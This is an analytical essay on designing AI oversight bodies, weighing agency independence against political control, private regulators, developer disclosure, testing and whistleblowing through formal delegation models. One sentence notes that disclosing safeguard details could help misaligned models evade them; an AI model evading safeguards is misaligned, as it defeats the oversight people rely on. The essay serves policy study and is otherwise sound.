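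When two lawmakers must both agree to change a statute, they can't credibly promise to keep it up to date, because one of them will always like the way it has drifted and block the correction. Once they have delegated to an agency, the same veto protects the agency's discretion, since neither can take it away without the other.

Limiting the agency's discretion makes results fluctuate again. Suppose the agency wants 1.45, and the legislator drafting the bill wants less than 1. Under the paper's formulas, the drafter would cap the agency's policy at about 1.73. If drift then lowered results by 0.5, the agency would need a policy of 1.95 to stay at 1.45, and the cap would let the result fall to 1.23. The drafter would do better still by choosing an agency that wants 1.39 and giving it full discretion. This favours choosing carefully who runs a body over writing tight rules for it, but it assumes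 that everyone knows the agency's aims and that they never change.

### Forms of overreach in AI

The models represent overreach as a single number, but an AI oversight body can depart from its creator's wishes in several ways, which need different remedies. One is to widen its mandate. Ball's example is the American export controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022 with a narrow range of products for China. Smugglers and intermediaries found ways around them, and within about two years officials had proposed to regulate large data centres and the spread of advanced models worldwide. But the Biden administration chose to widen these controls, so the case is better evidence that enforcement tends to expand than that agencies defy their creators' wishes.

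A body can also be too cautious while staying within its mandate. The public will blame officials for a disaster caused by a model they approved, but few people will notice the benefits lost when officials delay a safe one. Suppose a model offers benefits worth 1 and has a 5% chance of causing harm worth 10. Its expected value is 0.5, so the government would want it released. A body that gave the benefits only a fifth of their proper weight would calculate an expected loss of 0.3 and block it. A court would struggle to detect this, because the body would be weighing risks as the law told it to.

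Rivals and interest groups may try to use the body for their own ends. AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, doctors, media companies and others, who could all lobby a regulator with authority over every advanced model. Ball cites a Nevada bill as an example of rules that would require licensed professionals to review AI work that competes with their own. Such a rule might protect patients or clients, but it would also protect the profession's fees.

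A power to halt models is open to political misuse because a halt makes the company lose money immediately. A politician with an emergency shutdown power, such as one proposed in California, could threaten to use it against a company whose chatbot gave unwelcome answers before an election. The threat might work without any official decision that a court could review. Giving ministers an easy way to override the independent body would increase this risk. They could correct the body if it was too cautious or had strayed from its mandate, but they could also direct it against a company they disliked.

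### Ball's case against a central regulator

Ball concludes that the United States should not put a single government regulator in charge of frontier AI, because of the pressure interest groups exert. He argues that disputes over who gains and loses from AI are political, so legislatures should settle them openly instead of passing them to an agency that claims to be purely technical. A central regulator would also have a monopoly, and Americans distrust monopolies in almost every other service.

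Ball also has practical objections. Government agencies adopt new technology slowly, and overseeing AI will probably require using a lot of AI. Congress may not pay for the work. It has underfunded the bureau that enforces the chip controls, even though both parties support the controls. Companies may refuse to share sensitive information with a regulator that could use it against them. Ball doesn't press the common complaint that governments can't hire experts, because by most accounts the British and American institutes had recruited well.

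His alternative is a market in private regulators. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one, undergo a yearly audit and receive a certificate protecting it from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models. Reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers would lose that protection. To deter developers from choosing the most lenient body, the commission could cancel a body's licence for negligence, which would end the protection for every developer it had certified.

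Parts of the case against a central regulator can be challenged. Interest groups lobby legislatures too, and Ball accepts that any form of regulation carries this risk. His argument applies mainly to a general-purpose regulator. Lawyers and teachers, for example, would gain little by lobbying an agency that could consider only whether a model helps people make biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks. Slow technology and small budgets would probably make a regulator weak rather than overbearing, although a weak licensing agency can still do harm by leaving applications unanswered.

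Under the private alternative, developers could leave a needlessly strict body, which would restrain excessive caution, but they could also leave one that was right to be strict. Ball relies on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this, and that threat has a very high k in the override model. If one body certified three developers and missed serious faults at one of them, the commission could act only by revoking the body's licence, which would also punish the other two developers. It might therefore tolerate a lot of bad auditing. But a commission under political pressure could use the licence to threaten all three developers at once.

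The legal protection would also prevent victims from suing a certified developer over a user's misuse of its model. Ball suggests legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as incidents with less than $500 million of property damage. They could also replace it with a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which victims could try to disprove. Either change would make joining less attractive to developers.

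### What each restraint costs in independence

A narrow mandate limits what a body may do but leaves it free within those limits. Ball wants the licensing commission to have a narrow mandate, with strong powers to investigate and to cancel licences but no broad power to make rules. Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet also favour narrow mandates where policy-makers are strongly biased. In their model, society then does better to delegate to an agency with such a mandate than to leave the matter to the legislature.

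A mandate can limit how much a body may demand, as well as which subjects it covers. In the first example, the government was better off without an office whose bias was 0.6. Suppose every level of strictness within some range is equally likely to be the right one. The best cap on strictness is 0.6 below the top of the range, and it reduces the government's average loss from 0.36 to 0.19, which makes delegation worthwhile. But the office would then have to treat the most dangerous models 0.6 too leniently, which could defeat the purpose of a body that exists to prevent rare disasters.

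A duty to give reasons restricts the body less, because the body still makes the decision. It also gives the body's creator the information it needs to judge whether an override is justified. If the government must publish its own reasons for overriding, k rises and the body becomes more independent. An appeal restricts the body more, and how much depends on the court's powers. Callander and Krehbiel cite work on American courts, which usually leave an agency's policy alone unless its conduct is "arbitrary or capricious". A court that could retry the whole question would in effect become the regulator. Even a limited appeal can take months, which matters little for a published report but a great deal for an order to stop a dangerous model.

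Sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, are a much more damaging restraint. They help when nobody yet knows whether a power will be useful, but they let the body's opponents block renewal at any veto point. In the earlier example, a party with a 70% chance of winning each of the presidency and the two chambers of Congress had a 97% chance of keeping its policy through the next election. If the policy's statute needed renewal and opponents refused, the party would have to win all three, and the chance would fall to 34%.

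A sunset clause would also undo the bargain in Callander and Krehbiel's model. If the agency's authority expired after the first period, whichever legislator liked the way the old statute had drifted would refuse to renew that authority. Legislators could reduce the damage by letting only the most dangerous powers expire. For example, the power to halt models might lapse after five years while the office kept its staff, budget and right to test.

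Separating the power to publish from the power to block takes almost no independence from the publishing body. A mistaken report can harm a company, but the company can answer it, whereas a mistaken halt stops its business. Whoever sets up the body that tests and reports can therefore protect it strongly from being overridden, and leave the power to block with a minister, a court or another agency that is easier to correct. In the United States, this division also fits the law after *Trump v. Slaughter*, which leaves more room to protect bodies that only gather information.

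The weakness of separating testing from the power to block a model is that nobody may act on the testing body's reports. The Belfer Center's study found that binding action is rare. A law could require the blocking authority to respond publicly to each serious finding within a set time. It could also let the testing body impose a short pause that would lapse unless the blocking authority confirmed it, so that a dangerous model would not stay on sale while officials decided what to do.

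## Balancing durability against overreach

Insulating an oversight body helps protect it from a hostile successor, but keeping some control over it limits the risk of overreach. In models that include both risks, partial independence is usually best. *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Stephenson, 2008) reaches this result from assumptions that seem to favour full political control. In its model, the agency has no special expertise, leans to one side and ignores public opinion, while the president agrees with the median voter on average. The median voter is still better off if the agency is partly insulated from the president.

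### Why being right on average isn't enough

Stephenson compares two archers. One always misses by ten inches, half the time to the left and half to the right. The other always hits two inches to the right of the bull's-eye. The first archer's shots average out to a bull's-eye, but each of the second archer's shots lands much closer. Presidents resemble the first archer, since Republicans are usually more conservative than the median voter and Democrats more liberal. Voters live under one president at a time, so the average distance between the policy and what they want matters to them even if the policies average out to what they want.

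In Stephenson's model a president can change an agency's policy, but each further step costs more time and political capital than the last. The president therefore stops part of the way, and stops sooner if the agency is better insulated. If β is the degree of insulation, from 0 to 1, the result is a weighted average:

policy = β × agency's position + (1 − β) × president's position

The more a president disagrees with an agency, the further insulation moves the outcome from what that president wants. In one of Stephenson's examples, a workplace safety agency wants no cancer deaths in an industry, whatever the expense, while a Democratic president would accept one a year and a Republican two. With light insulation, the results are 0.67 and 1.33 deaths a year. Making the agency twice as hard for presidents to control lowers them to 0.5 and 1. The gap between the two presidents' results narrows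 from 0.67 to 0.5, but both results are closer to what the agency wanted.

Another example shows how voters can gain from partial independence. Suppose the median voter wants the Justice Department to spend 3% of its enforcement budget on immigration cases, and the department's staff would spend 2%. A Democratic president would spend 1% and a Republican 5%, with equal chances of winning. Spending misses the voter's target by an average of 2 percentage points under full presidential control and by 1 point if the department is fully independent. If presidents can move the department only a third of the way, it spends 3% under the Republican and about 1.7% under the Democrat, so the average miss is 0.67 points.

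The gain from partial independence is smaller when the agency is more extreme. Stephenson imagines an environmental agency that wants a pollution limit of 0.02 parts per million when the voter wants 0.10, and presidents who could want anything from 0.03 to 0.17. A fully independent agency misses the voter's preferred limit by 0.08, and an agency fully controlled by the president misses it by 0.035 on average. Letting presidents move the agency three-quarters of the way toward their own preferred limit reduces the average miss to 0.030, only 14% less than under full control.

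If the voter's loss is the square of the distance, the best degree of insulation is:

β = σ² / (σ² + ρ² + b²)

Here σ² measures how far presidents tend to stray from the voter, b is the agency's initial distance from the voter, and ρ² measures how much the voter's wishes are likely to shift after the agency is set up. The result is zero only if presidents never stray. Stephenson notes that a change in circumstances has the same effect as a change in voters' wishes, which matters for AI because the right policy may change every few months. Such changes would favour less insulation for an office that kept applying its original tests, though an office that updated its tests on its own would lose less from them.

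### What the result depends on

Partial insulation makes sense largely because designers have to set up the agency before they know who will govern. If the voter knew everyone's positions in advance, they would often prefer either full independence or full presidential control. Suppose an AI office is stricter than the voter would like. If the president is stricter still, the voter wants the office fully independent. If the president's position lies between the voter's and the office's, the voter wants full presidential control. Partial insulation is best only when the president is more lenient than the voter would like, because the president's leniency then offsets the office's strictness.

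The weighted average also depends on control becoming harder as the president exerts more of it. A fixed penalty for overriding the body, as in Lohmann's model, would instead leave the body free to act up to some limit. The result also requires voters to care about policy at each moment, not just its long-run average. If a strict term made up for a lax one, full presidential control would be best. That kind of offsetting seems unlikely for dangerous AI models, since strict testing in the next term can't undo the harm from a model released in this one.

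Stephenson's result doesn't depend on weighting large errors more heavily, because the immigration and pollution examples measure each error only by its size. Stephenson also thinks the best level of insulation is more than negligible in practice. Studies of American politics find that the parties are far from the median voter, that most agencies are moderate and that public opinion changes slowly. All three findings favour substantial insulation, but none of the studies concerns AI.

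### A small model of the creator's choice

Stephenson measures success by the median voter's wishes, whereas a creator usually wants to protect its own policy. The following illustration, with invented numbers, adapts the weighted average to the creator's aim. The creator's preferred level of strictness is 0. The oversight body has independence i and a bias that averages zero, with a typical size of B (variance B²). With probability p, the government in office is a successor that wants a policy at distance d from the creator's. Otherwise it agrees with the creator.

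policy = i × body's position + (1 − i) × government's position

If the loss is the square of the distance from 0, and the body's bias is unrelated to who wins the election, then:

expected loss = i²B² + p(1 − i)²d²

best i = pd² / (B² + pd²)

As independence increases, the first term of the loss (from overreach) grows and the second (from the successor) shrinks. In the table, d is 1.

| Chance of a successor (p) | Typical bias (B) | Best independence (i) | Loss at best i | Loss with none | Loss with full independence |
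|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the successor is fairly likely and the body's bias is only half as large as the successor's disagreement, so the creator gives the body more say than the government. Doubling the typical bias reduces the best independence to 0.29, because the body is now as far from the creator's wishes as the successor would be, and its bias applies whoever wins. Reducing the chance of a successor to 0.1 also gives 0.29, because the body's bias is unchanged but the creator has less to fear from leaving control with the government. The two results are identical because doubling B multiplies B² by four, and reducing the chance of a successor divides p by four.

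A little independence is always worth having in this model. In the first row, raising i from 0 to 0.1 reduces the expected loss from the successor by 0.076 and increases the expected loss from the body's bias by less than 0.003. Raising i from 0.9 to 1 reduces the loss from the successor by only 0.004 and increases the loss from bias by about 0.048. The creator should therefore stop short of full independence unless it trusts the body completely.

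The level of independence doesn't need to be exactly right. Setting i at 0.4 or 0.8 in the first row gives a loss of about 0.18, compared with 0.15 at the best level and 0.40 with no independence. But i is the body's actual weight in the final policy, and a score of 0.62 on an index of formal independence wouldn't necessarily give the body a weight of 0.62.

A middle level of independence can stop being the best choice if struggles over the body take a lot of effort. Stephenson considers a president whose efforts to control an agency take time away from other work that voters value. If this harms voters 60% as much as it harms the president, then under Stephenson's formula a best level of 0.62 rises to 0.79, and a best level of 0.29 falls to zero. Both extremes save effort because a president gives up fighting a very independent agency and has no need to fight one without protection. The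 small model leaves out this lost effort. It also leaves out capture, which could add a loss that grows with independence from government.

### When turnover weakens the case for independence

In the small model, a higher chance of losing power always justifies more independence. Pardow Lorenzo (2020), in *Political Insulation, Technical Expertise and the Technocrat's Paradox*, argues that it can justify less. The paper separates political risk, that someone will change the policy, from technical risk, that the policy won't work as intended. For example, a government might preserve a safety test that turns out to miss dangerous models. Scholars generally assume that each risk strengthens the other as a reason for independence. Pardow Lorenzo accepts this only when legislators expect to benefit from good technical decisions. If they expect to lose power soon, they try to entrench their policy,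 and the political and technical reasons become substitutes.

Slides from a talk by the same author, *¿Independencia técnica o control político?* (Pardow, 2017), contain formulas for both cases. In the notation of the small model, let S be the political risk, pd², and let T be the variance of technical errors. Suppose the body cares about results and adjusts the policy to cancel any technical error it finds. A creator that also cares about results gains from those adjustments, so its best level of independence is:

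best i = (S + T) / (S + T + B²)

A creator that cares only about keeping the policy as written regards the same adjustments as unwanted departures from it:

best i = S / (S + T + B²)

With S at 0.4, B² at 0.25 and no technical risk, both formulas give 0.62. If technical risk (T) is 0.35, the first rises to 0.75 and the second falls to 0.40. Technical risk therefore makes independence more attractive to one creator and less attractive to the other.

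More political risk raises the best level of independence, i, in both formulas, as it does in the small model. Turnover can lower the best i only by changing what the creator cares about. If a creator with a 10% chance of losing power cares about results, while one with a 40% chance cares only about the policy as written, the best i falls from 0.64 to 0.40. If the weight a creator puts on results instead falls gradually, in line with its chance of staying in office, the best i hardly changes, going from 0.59 to 0.61. With this gradual change, turnover lowers the best i only if T is above about 0.39. At a T of 1, for example, the best i falls from 0.74 to 0.61.

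Whether the argument applies to AI depends on whether politicians stop caring about results when they leave office. A minister who mainly wants credit for a testing programme might stop caring. But a party that set up a body to prevent AI-assisted biological attacks would still suffer from such an attack in opposition, so the first formula seems to suit safety policy better.

The evidence for the substitutes argument is limited. Pardow Lorenzo compares Chilean reforms of the 1920s, which rested on a democratic consensus that politicians expected to last for decades, with those of the 1980s, when a military government knew its rule was ending. Pardow Lorenzo attributes the difference in insulation to this contrast, but the two periods differed in many other ways. Gilardi found that independence fell slightly at the highest levels of turnover, which would fit the argument, but de Figueiredo's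 games also predict this.

Pardow also distinguishes stability, where independence protects something close to what the median voter would choose, from entrenchment, where one political extreme protects its own policy. The small model doesn't separate the two cases because it includes only the creator's losses. If an outgoing government staffs an AI office with people who share its views exactly, B is zero and the government wants the office to be fully independent. But if those views are 2 units from the median voter's and presidents typically stray by 1, the best level of independence for voters under Stephenson's formula is only 0.20, even if voters' wishes never change.

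### What rival parties can gain from a shared regulator

In the small model, the successor is a threat, but rivals may also agree on a body that both prefer to a policy that changes after every election. *Politically Induced Regulatory Risk and Independent Regulatory Agencies* (Strausz 2017) models two parties that regulate a monopoly. Both care about consumers and profits, but one gives profits more weight and would have the firm produce more. If the election winner sets the regulator's aims, the firm's output depends on who wins.

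Such swings hurt both parties because consumers lose more from a shortfall than they gain from an equal surplus. The swings can also raise or lower average output, which pleases one party and displeases the other. So at least one party always dislikes the uncertainty, though the other may like it. Strausz shows that both can still gain by agreeing before the election on a regulator whose aims don't depend on who wins.

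A simplified version with squared losses shows why. Suppose one party wants a policy of 0, the other wants 1, and each has an even chance of winning. Without a deal, each expects a loss of 0.5. A regulator that always chose 0.5 would halve each party's expected loss to 0.25, and both parties would gain from any fixed policy between about 0.29 and 0.71. If the first party had an 80% chance of winning, the range would shift towards its position, to between about 0.11 and 0.45. The parties would still have to bargain over which policy in that range to choose.

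Both parties could improve on a deal that let the policy vary with the winner, since each could give up some of what it gets after winning in exchange for a better result after losing. The best agreements therefore make the regulator fully independent of the election. This fits the small model, where the best i is 1 if B is zero, because Strausz assumes that the regulator faithfully pursues the agreed aims. The creator's usual motive for insulation is different. It is strongest when a government is certain to lose, but then its opponent is certain to win and has no reason to make a deal.

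Strausz's example is the US postal service. Before 1970, its head sat in the president's cabinet and typically changed when another party took the White House, while Congress set postal rates. After a crippling strike, the two parties agreed to make the postal service an independent establishment and give power over rates to a new five-member commission, with no more than three members from one party. They also kept the service public, against the advice of a presidential commission that wanted it to make a profit. A 2006 reform kept the party-balance rule and strengthened the commission's independence.

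The model assumes that the winner of an election can't replace the regulator, which *Trump v. Slaughter* has made harder to guarantee in the United States. Strausz also notes that when parties differ little, the gains may not justify the trouble of negotiating. An AI oversight body seems most likely to win support from both parties if they disagree enough to fear each other's policy but can both accept a compromise.

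### Officials who can't be voted out

Independence can be useful even if everyone wants the same policy. *Dynamic Incentives and the Optimal Delegation of Political Power* (Eggertsson and Le Borgne, Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, 2005) models a politician who either makes a difficult decision in each of two periods or appoints a technocrat to make both. The politician faces an election between the periods, but nobody can dismiss the technocrat.

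The technocrat has more reason to learn the job, because effort in the first period improves decisions in the second, while a politician may lose office before using that knowledge. Politicians also have a reason to follow public opinion when their own information contradicts it. If a politician goes against the public and is wrong, voters conclude that the politician has poor judgement, but they learn nothing about the ability of a politician who makes the same mistake as the public. In the model, politicians who follow public opinion always win re-election, and society would always do better to delegate the decision.

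The drawback is that the technocrat may be incompetent. In a numerical example, delegation is slightly better for the politician when a good official makes the right decision 20 percentage points more often than a bad one. It becomes slightly worse when the gap is 40 points, because the chance to vote out a bad official is then more valuable. Complex tasks make delegation more attractive, while uncertainty about candidates' ability and the private rewards of holding power make it less so. Those rewards sometimes lead politicians to keep tasks that society would prefer them to delegate.

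AI oversight is complex, which favours delegation. A minister might also waive a test for a popular model to avoid standing alone against public opinion, while an official with a secure job could insist on it. But few people have run an AI testing agency, so good candidates are hard to identify, and the risk of appointing someone incompetent would increase B² in the small model. Eggertsson and Le Borgne compare only an elected politician with a technocrat whom nobody can remove. A fixed term of several years might preserve much of the official's reason to learn while limiting the damage from a poor appointment.

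### Which quantities a creator could estimate

The chance of a successor, p, is the easiest part of the small model to estimate. Polls and past elections give a rough figure for a government. A company could look at how often its leaders change, but it would have fewer cases.

The distance to the successor's policy, d, is harder to estimate. Researchers can place parties on a scale by their votes and public statements, and Stephenson cites several studies that do so for American politics in general. But AI policy is newer, and parties may change their positions before they take office. The British and American testing institutes have both been through changes of government, which show how much d can vary.

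To measure formal independence, a creator could use Gilardi's index or the measure in *Beyond Cabinet vs Commission*, which draws on 50 structural features of US federal agencies, including limits on politicians' power to appoint key decision-makers. A body's influence in practice is harder to see, but one sign is how long its leaders stay. Pardow found that heads of Chile's ordinary supervisory agencies lasted about three years, compared with 6.3 years at the central bank and other bodies with more formal independence. But longer tenure didn't mean less politics, because appointees to most of the multi-member bodies with staggered terms had stronger party ties than those chosen through Chile's civil service competitions.

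Technical risk is only partly measurable. A creator could count how often later tests overturn earlier results, or how often evaluators disagree about the same model. Neither count would help much in estimating the risk of rare disasters, which may matter most.

The body's bias, B, is the hardest to estimate. Stephenson cites surveys in which experts rated the political leanings of established American agencies, but a new AI body has no record for experts to judge. If its typical bias is equally likely to be 0.3 or 1, and p is 0.4, the best i is 0.42. A creator that used the midpoint, 0.65, would choose 0.49, which is too high because squaring the bias gives the larger value more weight.

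Even a long record of an AI office's decisions might not show whether it is overreaching. If the office delays a model that ministers would have released, it may be too cautious, or it may know something they don't. To tell which, ministers would need to know how dangerous the model was, and the developer holds much of that information.

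## When only the developer has the information

Most of the delegation models so far assume that the oversight body knows more than its creator. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, note that political scientists have usually assumed the expertise is inside government, while economists who study regulation see the central problem as getting information out of the company. AI looks more like the economists' case. An office that has to ask the developer how dangerous a model is may know little more than the minister who set it up, and protecting the office from the minister doesn't give it any more information.

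### A regulator that learns from the firm

The political scientist Nolan McCarty models this problem in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In his model, a firm holds most of the knowledge about what different policies would do, which is what he means by a complex industry. A legislature first decides whether to give an agency power over the firm. The firm then decides how much to invest in regulating itself, which for an AI developer might mean researching risks and designing safeguards. The agency can learn only by monitoring these efforts, and it regulates with what it has learned.

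In this model, outcomes move towards what the firm wants as policy becomes more complex, even without bribes or job offers. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm also invests less in self-regulation, because it fears the agency will use the results against it. McCarty came to the argument while working on the politics of the financial crisis, and summed it up in a blog post, *new working paper* (2011), as a tendency for policy in complex areas to favour the regulated industry.

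An example with invented numbers shows how both effects can arise. Suppose the right level of safeguards for a new AI model is uncertain, with a variance of 0.49, and the developer can discover it through research that costs 0.35. The developer wants safeguards 0.4 more lenient than the legislature does, and a strict office would want them 0.2 stricter than the legislature does. With probability m, the office sees enough of the research to impose its own preferred level. Otherwise it can't write a workable rule and leaves the developer's safeguards in place. Losses are squared distances, as before.

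Without research, the developer has to guess and loses 0.49. With research, it loses 0.36 whenever the strict office takes over, because the two want levels 0.6 apart. The developer does the research only if 0.49 − 0.36m is more than 0.35, so m must be below about 0.39.

| Office | Chance it learns enough (m) | Does the developer do the research? | Average result, compared with the legislature's wishes | Legislature's loss |
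|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Yes | 0.40 too lenient | 0.16 |
| Strict | 0.1 | Yes | 0.34 too lenient | 0.15 |
| Strict | 0.3 | Yes | 0.22 too lenient | 0.12 |
| Strict | 0.8 | No | 0.40 too lenient, with large errors | 0.65 |
| Lenient | 0.8 | Yes | 0.16 too lenient | 0.04 |

Greater complexity means a lower m. As m falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the result moves most of the way to what the developer would have chosen, even though the office is just as strict.

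The legislature has two reasons not to delegate in this example. If the office learns very little, it barely improves on self-regulation and may not be worth its running costs. If a strict office learns a lot, the developer stops doing the research and everyone is worse off than with no office. The lenient office in the last row wants safeguards 0.1 weaker than the legislature does, and it gives the best result because the developer doesn't mind what it learns. A legislature might sensibly choose such an office, even though the choice would look just like regulatory capture to outsiders.

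A legislature could try to avoid this by requiring the research, but requiring a report is easier than ensuring that it is good. Leitner and Yilmaz (2017), in *Regulating a Model*, find a similar problem in banking, where regulators rely on risk models that the banks produce. A bank can build several models and choose which to reveal. Monitoring lets the regulator find the others, but it also leads the bank to produce less information. Heavy monitoring is still worthwhile when the bank gains very little from the information, or when it gains a great deal and so will presumably produce it anyway. Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, argues more broadly that companies pay for much of the information regulators use because they hope to influence policy with it. Insulating regulators from that influence therefore leaves them with less information.

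### Reports that nobody can check

McCarty's agency can at least watch the firm at work, but a weaker body may only be able to ask questions. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much an informed party with its own interests will reveal when nobody can check its statements and lying carries no penalty. Economists call such statements cheap talk.

Suppose a model's true risk is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the developer knows the figure. The auditor wants the strictness of its requirements to match the risk, and the developer wants them lower by b. If b were 0.2 and the auditor believed exact figures, a developer whose model had a risk of 0.6 would report 0.4. The auditor can foresee this, so it can't simply trust exact figures.

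Vaguer reports can still be credible. With a b of 0.2, the developer can credibly report whether the risk is above or below 0.9, and the auditor sets its requirements in the middle of the reported range, at 0.95 or 0.45. A developer whose risk is exactly 0.9 would like requirements of 0.7, which is equally far from both. If its risk is higher it prefers 0.95, and if its risk is lower it prefers 0.45, so it has no reason to lie.

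The number of messages the developer can credibly distinguish, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The auditor's remaining error, measured as an average square, is:

error = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

| Distance between preferences (b) | Messages (N) | What the developer can credibly report | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | Below 0.53, 0.53 to 0.87, or above 0.87 | 0.016 |
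| 0.20 | 2 | Below or above 0.90 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | Nothing | 0.083 |

A more distant auditor learns less, and once b reaches 0.25 it learns nothing by asking. Reassuring reports also carry the least information. When b is 0.2, for example, a report of "below 0.9" covers nine-tenths of all models.

The formula implies that an auditor can do better by letting the developer decide. At a b of 0.2, it would lose b², or 0.04, compared with 0.061 if it asked the developer and then decided for itself. Letting the developer decide remains better until b reaches about 0.29. A creator whose views are 0.2 from the developer's could also pick an auditor whose views are three-quarters of the way towards the developer's. The creator's loss would fall from 0.061 to 0.038, because the auditor would learn enough to make up for its leniency.

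This is a surprisingly good case for a tame auditor, but it assumes that b is small and that nobody can ever check a report. The argument is also a poor guide where an undetected danger could be catastrophic, because the formula's penalty for an error grows only with the square of the error.

Better communication helps only a little. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, show that in a set-up like this one, a small chance of messages arriving garbled can improve the outcome for almost every value of b, but few governments would want a safety office to rely on garbled messages.

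Asking several companies may not help either. In Callander and Li's model, firms advise a regulator on whether to approve a new technology, and AI is one of their examples. Newcomers earn nothing unless the regulator approves it, so the regulator learns little from their support. The established firm already profits from the existing market, so its support is more informative, but it will support approval only if it expects to win the new market too. If all firms are equally likely to have the best product, it will support approval at most half the time with two firms and at most a tenth of the time with ten. More competition therefore leaves the regulator less well informed and less likely to approve.

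Callander and Li use FM radio as their historical case. In the 1930s RCA, the dominant radio company, told the American communications regulator that FM would interfere with existing stations and with television. Nobody could test the claim at the time, and the resulting restrictions held FM back for well over a decade. Their model doesn't cover technologies whose effects companies can document with hard evidence. Rivals would be much more useful to an AI office if they could prove what they said about each other.

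### Why silence can be incriminating

Hard evidence changes the problem because a developer can withhold it but can't fake it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of this kind of disclosure to 1981 work by the economists Grossman and Milgrom.

Suppose every developer has genuine test results showing its model's exact risk, again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and wants to look as safe as possible. If they all kept quiet, the auditor would assume the average, 0.5, so those below 0.5 would publish their results. The remaining silent developers would then average 0.75, so those below 0.75 would publish too, raising the average to 0.875. This continues until all but the riskiest developer have published, so the auditor can assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. Economists call this unravelling. The auditor learns just as much when its aims are opposed to the developers'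 as when they are closely aligned.

Unravelling stops early if some developers have innocent reasons for staying silent. Suppose half of them have never run the test and can't prove it. Developers with results above about 0.59 can stay silent and pass as untested, and the auditor's best guess for the whole silent group is also about 0.59. If only a fifth are untested, the cut-off rises to 0.69. A law requiring every developer to run the test would remove this excuse.

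Developers may also have good reasons to keep results secret. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that details of internal use and safeguards could reveal business methods to competitors, or help adversaries and misaligned models evade the safeguards. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried about legal and reputational consequences for anyone who discloses a risk before a fix exists. Confidential disclosure to an auditor would address some of these concerns, so refusing to show an auditor anything would be more suspicious than refusing to publish.

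If a developer doesn't publish a safety report for a model, an auditor can be suspicious about the silence only if it knows the model exists. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators have no independent way to find out which systems a developer uses internally or what those systems can do.

The audience also has to reward openness. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that most of the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge no AI risks. Companies that acknowledge risks get little credit and may attract criticism, so a silent company might be managing its risks well or ignoring them. Companies can also publish selectively. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes how sellers delay or bury bad news, or make their products hard to compare.

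A regulator can restore developers' incentive to disclose evidence by withholding approval until they do. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) argues that developers can evade rules partly because the regulator usually has to prove a violation. Moving the burden of proof to developers would help, but the rules would still have to specify which tests count, or developers would submit only the ones that went well.

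### Tests, penalties and whistleblowers

An oversight body that runs its own tests depends less on what the developer chooses to reveal. In the cheap-talk example with a b of 0.2, the developer's reports left an error of 0.061. A crude test that showed only whether the risk was above or below 0.5 would reduce the error to 0.021 without any report. A report from the developer would then add no information, because the developer's bias would be too large compared with the remaining range of possible risk.

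Rare failures are much harder to find. If 300 random trials turn up no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes around 30,000 trials without a failure. The body also needs to choose what it samples, because a developer could steer evaluators towards its safest systems. Heyes (1994), in *Endogenous Inspectability*, describes a similar tactic in which a factory sets up "sanitised areas" solely to pass inspection. An inspector who checks five of 20 outlets has a 25% chance of finding the one that breaks the rules, but only a 12.5% chance if the company adds 20 harmless ones.

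Penalties for false statements can make reports informative even if developers still understate their risks. Suppose b is 0.2 and the penalty is twice the square of the understatement. The developer understates its risk by 0.1, because going further would add more in penalties than it gained. An auditor who knows this can add 0.1 back to get the true figure. Blume and colleagues cite research in which a cost of lying leads to full disclosure when the scale has no end. On a scale that stops at zero, developers with very low risks would run out of room to understate them, so their reports would look alike.

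A penalty for lying deters a developer only if someone might discover the lie. A $10 million fine with a 2% chance of detection has an expected cost of $200,000, so an auditor or review board without tests or informants can't rely on fines.

Employees can supply evidence that an outside test would miss, such as a bad result that managers decided not to report. If ten employees know about it and each has an independent 10% chance of speaking up, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. If only two know, the chance is 19%. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes how California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. The law's whistleblower protections cover staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who came across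 a problem might not qualify. Concerns raised through an internal channel also don't automatically reach an outside body.

### Compliance on paper

A developer can meet every visible requirement and still do little to prevent harm. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models when this happens. In the model, a developer sells an AI system to a customer, such as a hospital, that requires a minimum standard of documentation and access. The developer chooses how far to open its system to checks and how much harm to prevent. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system, and a regulator can punish harm only if there is evidence.

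The developer meets only the minimum standard, because further openness costs money and makes penalties more likely. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance if the developer also prevents less harm than would be best for society. High switching costs make the problem worse. A hospital that has built its systems around one model can't credibly threaten to leave, so it has less use for evidence and monitors less.

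The developer's effort to prevent harm, e, is:

e = (penalty / cost of prevention) × (H + Δ)

H is the exposure to penalties created by the developer's own records and the customer's monitoring. Δ is the exposure created by independent testing, which the developer doesn't control. In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, the chance of harm is 0.6 if the developer does nothing, and eliminating that chance would be best for society. The third row below applies their equations to an extra case.

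| Switching cost | Independent testing (Δ) | Prevention (e) | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (9) | 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Low (1) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| High (9) | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Low (1) | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

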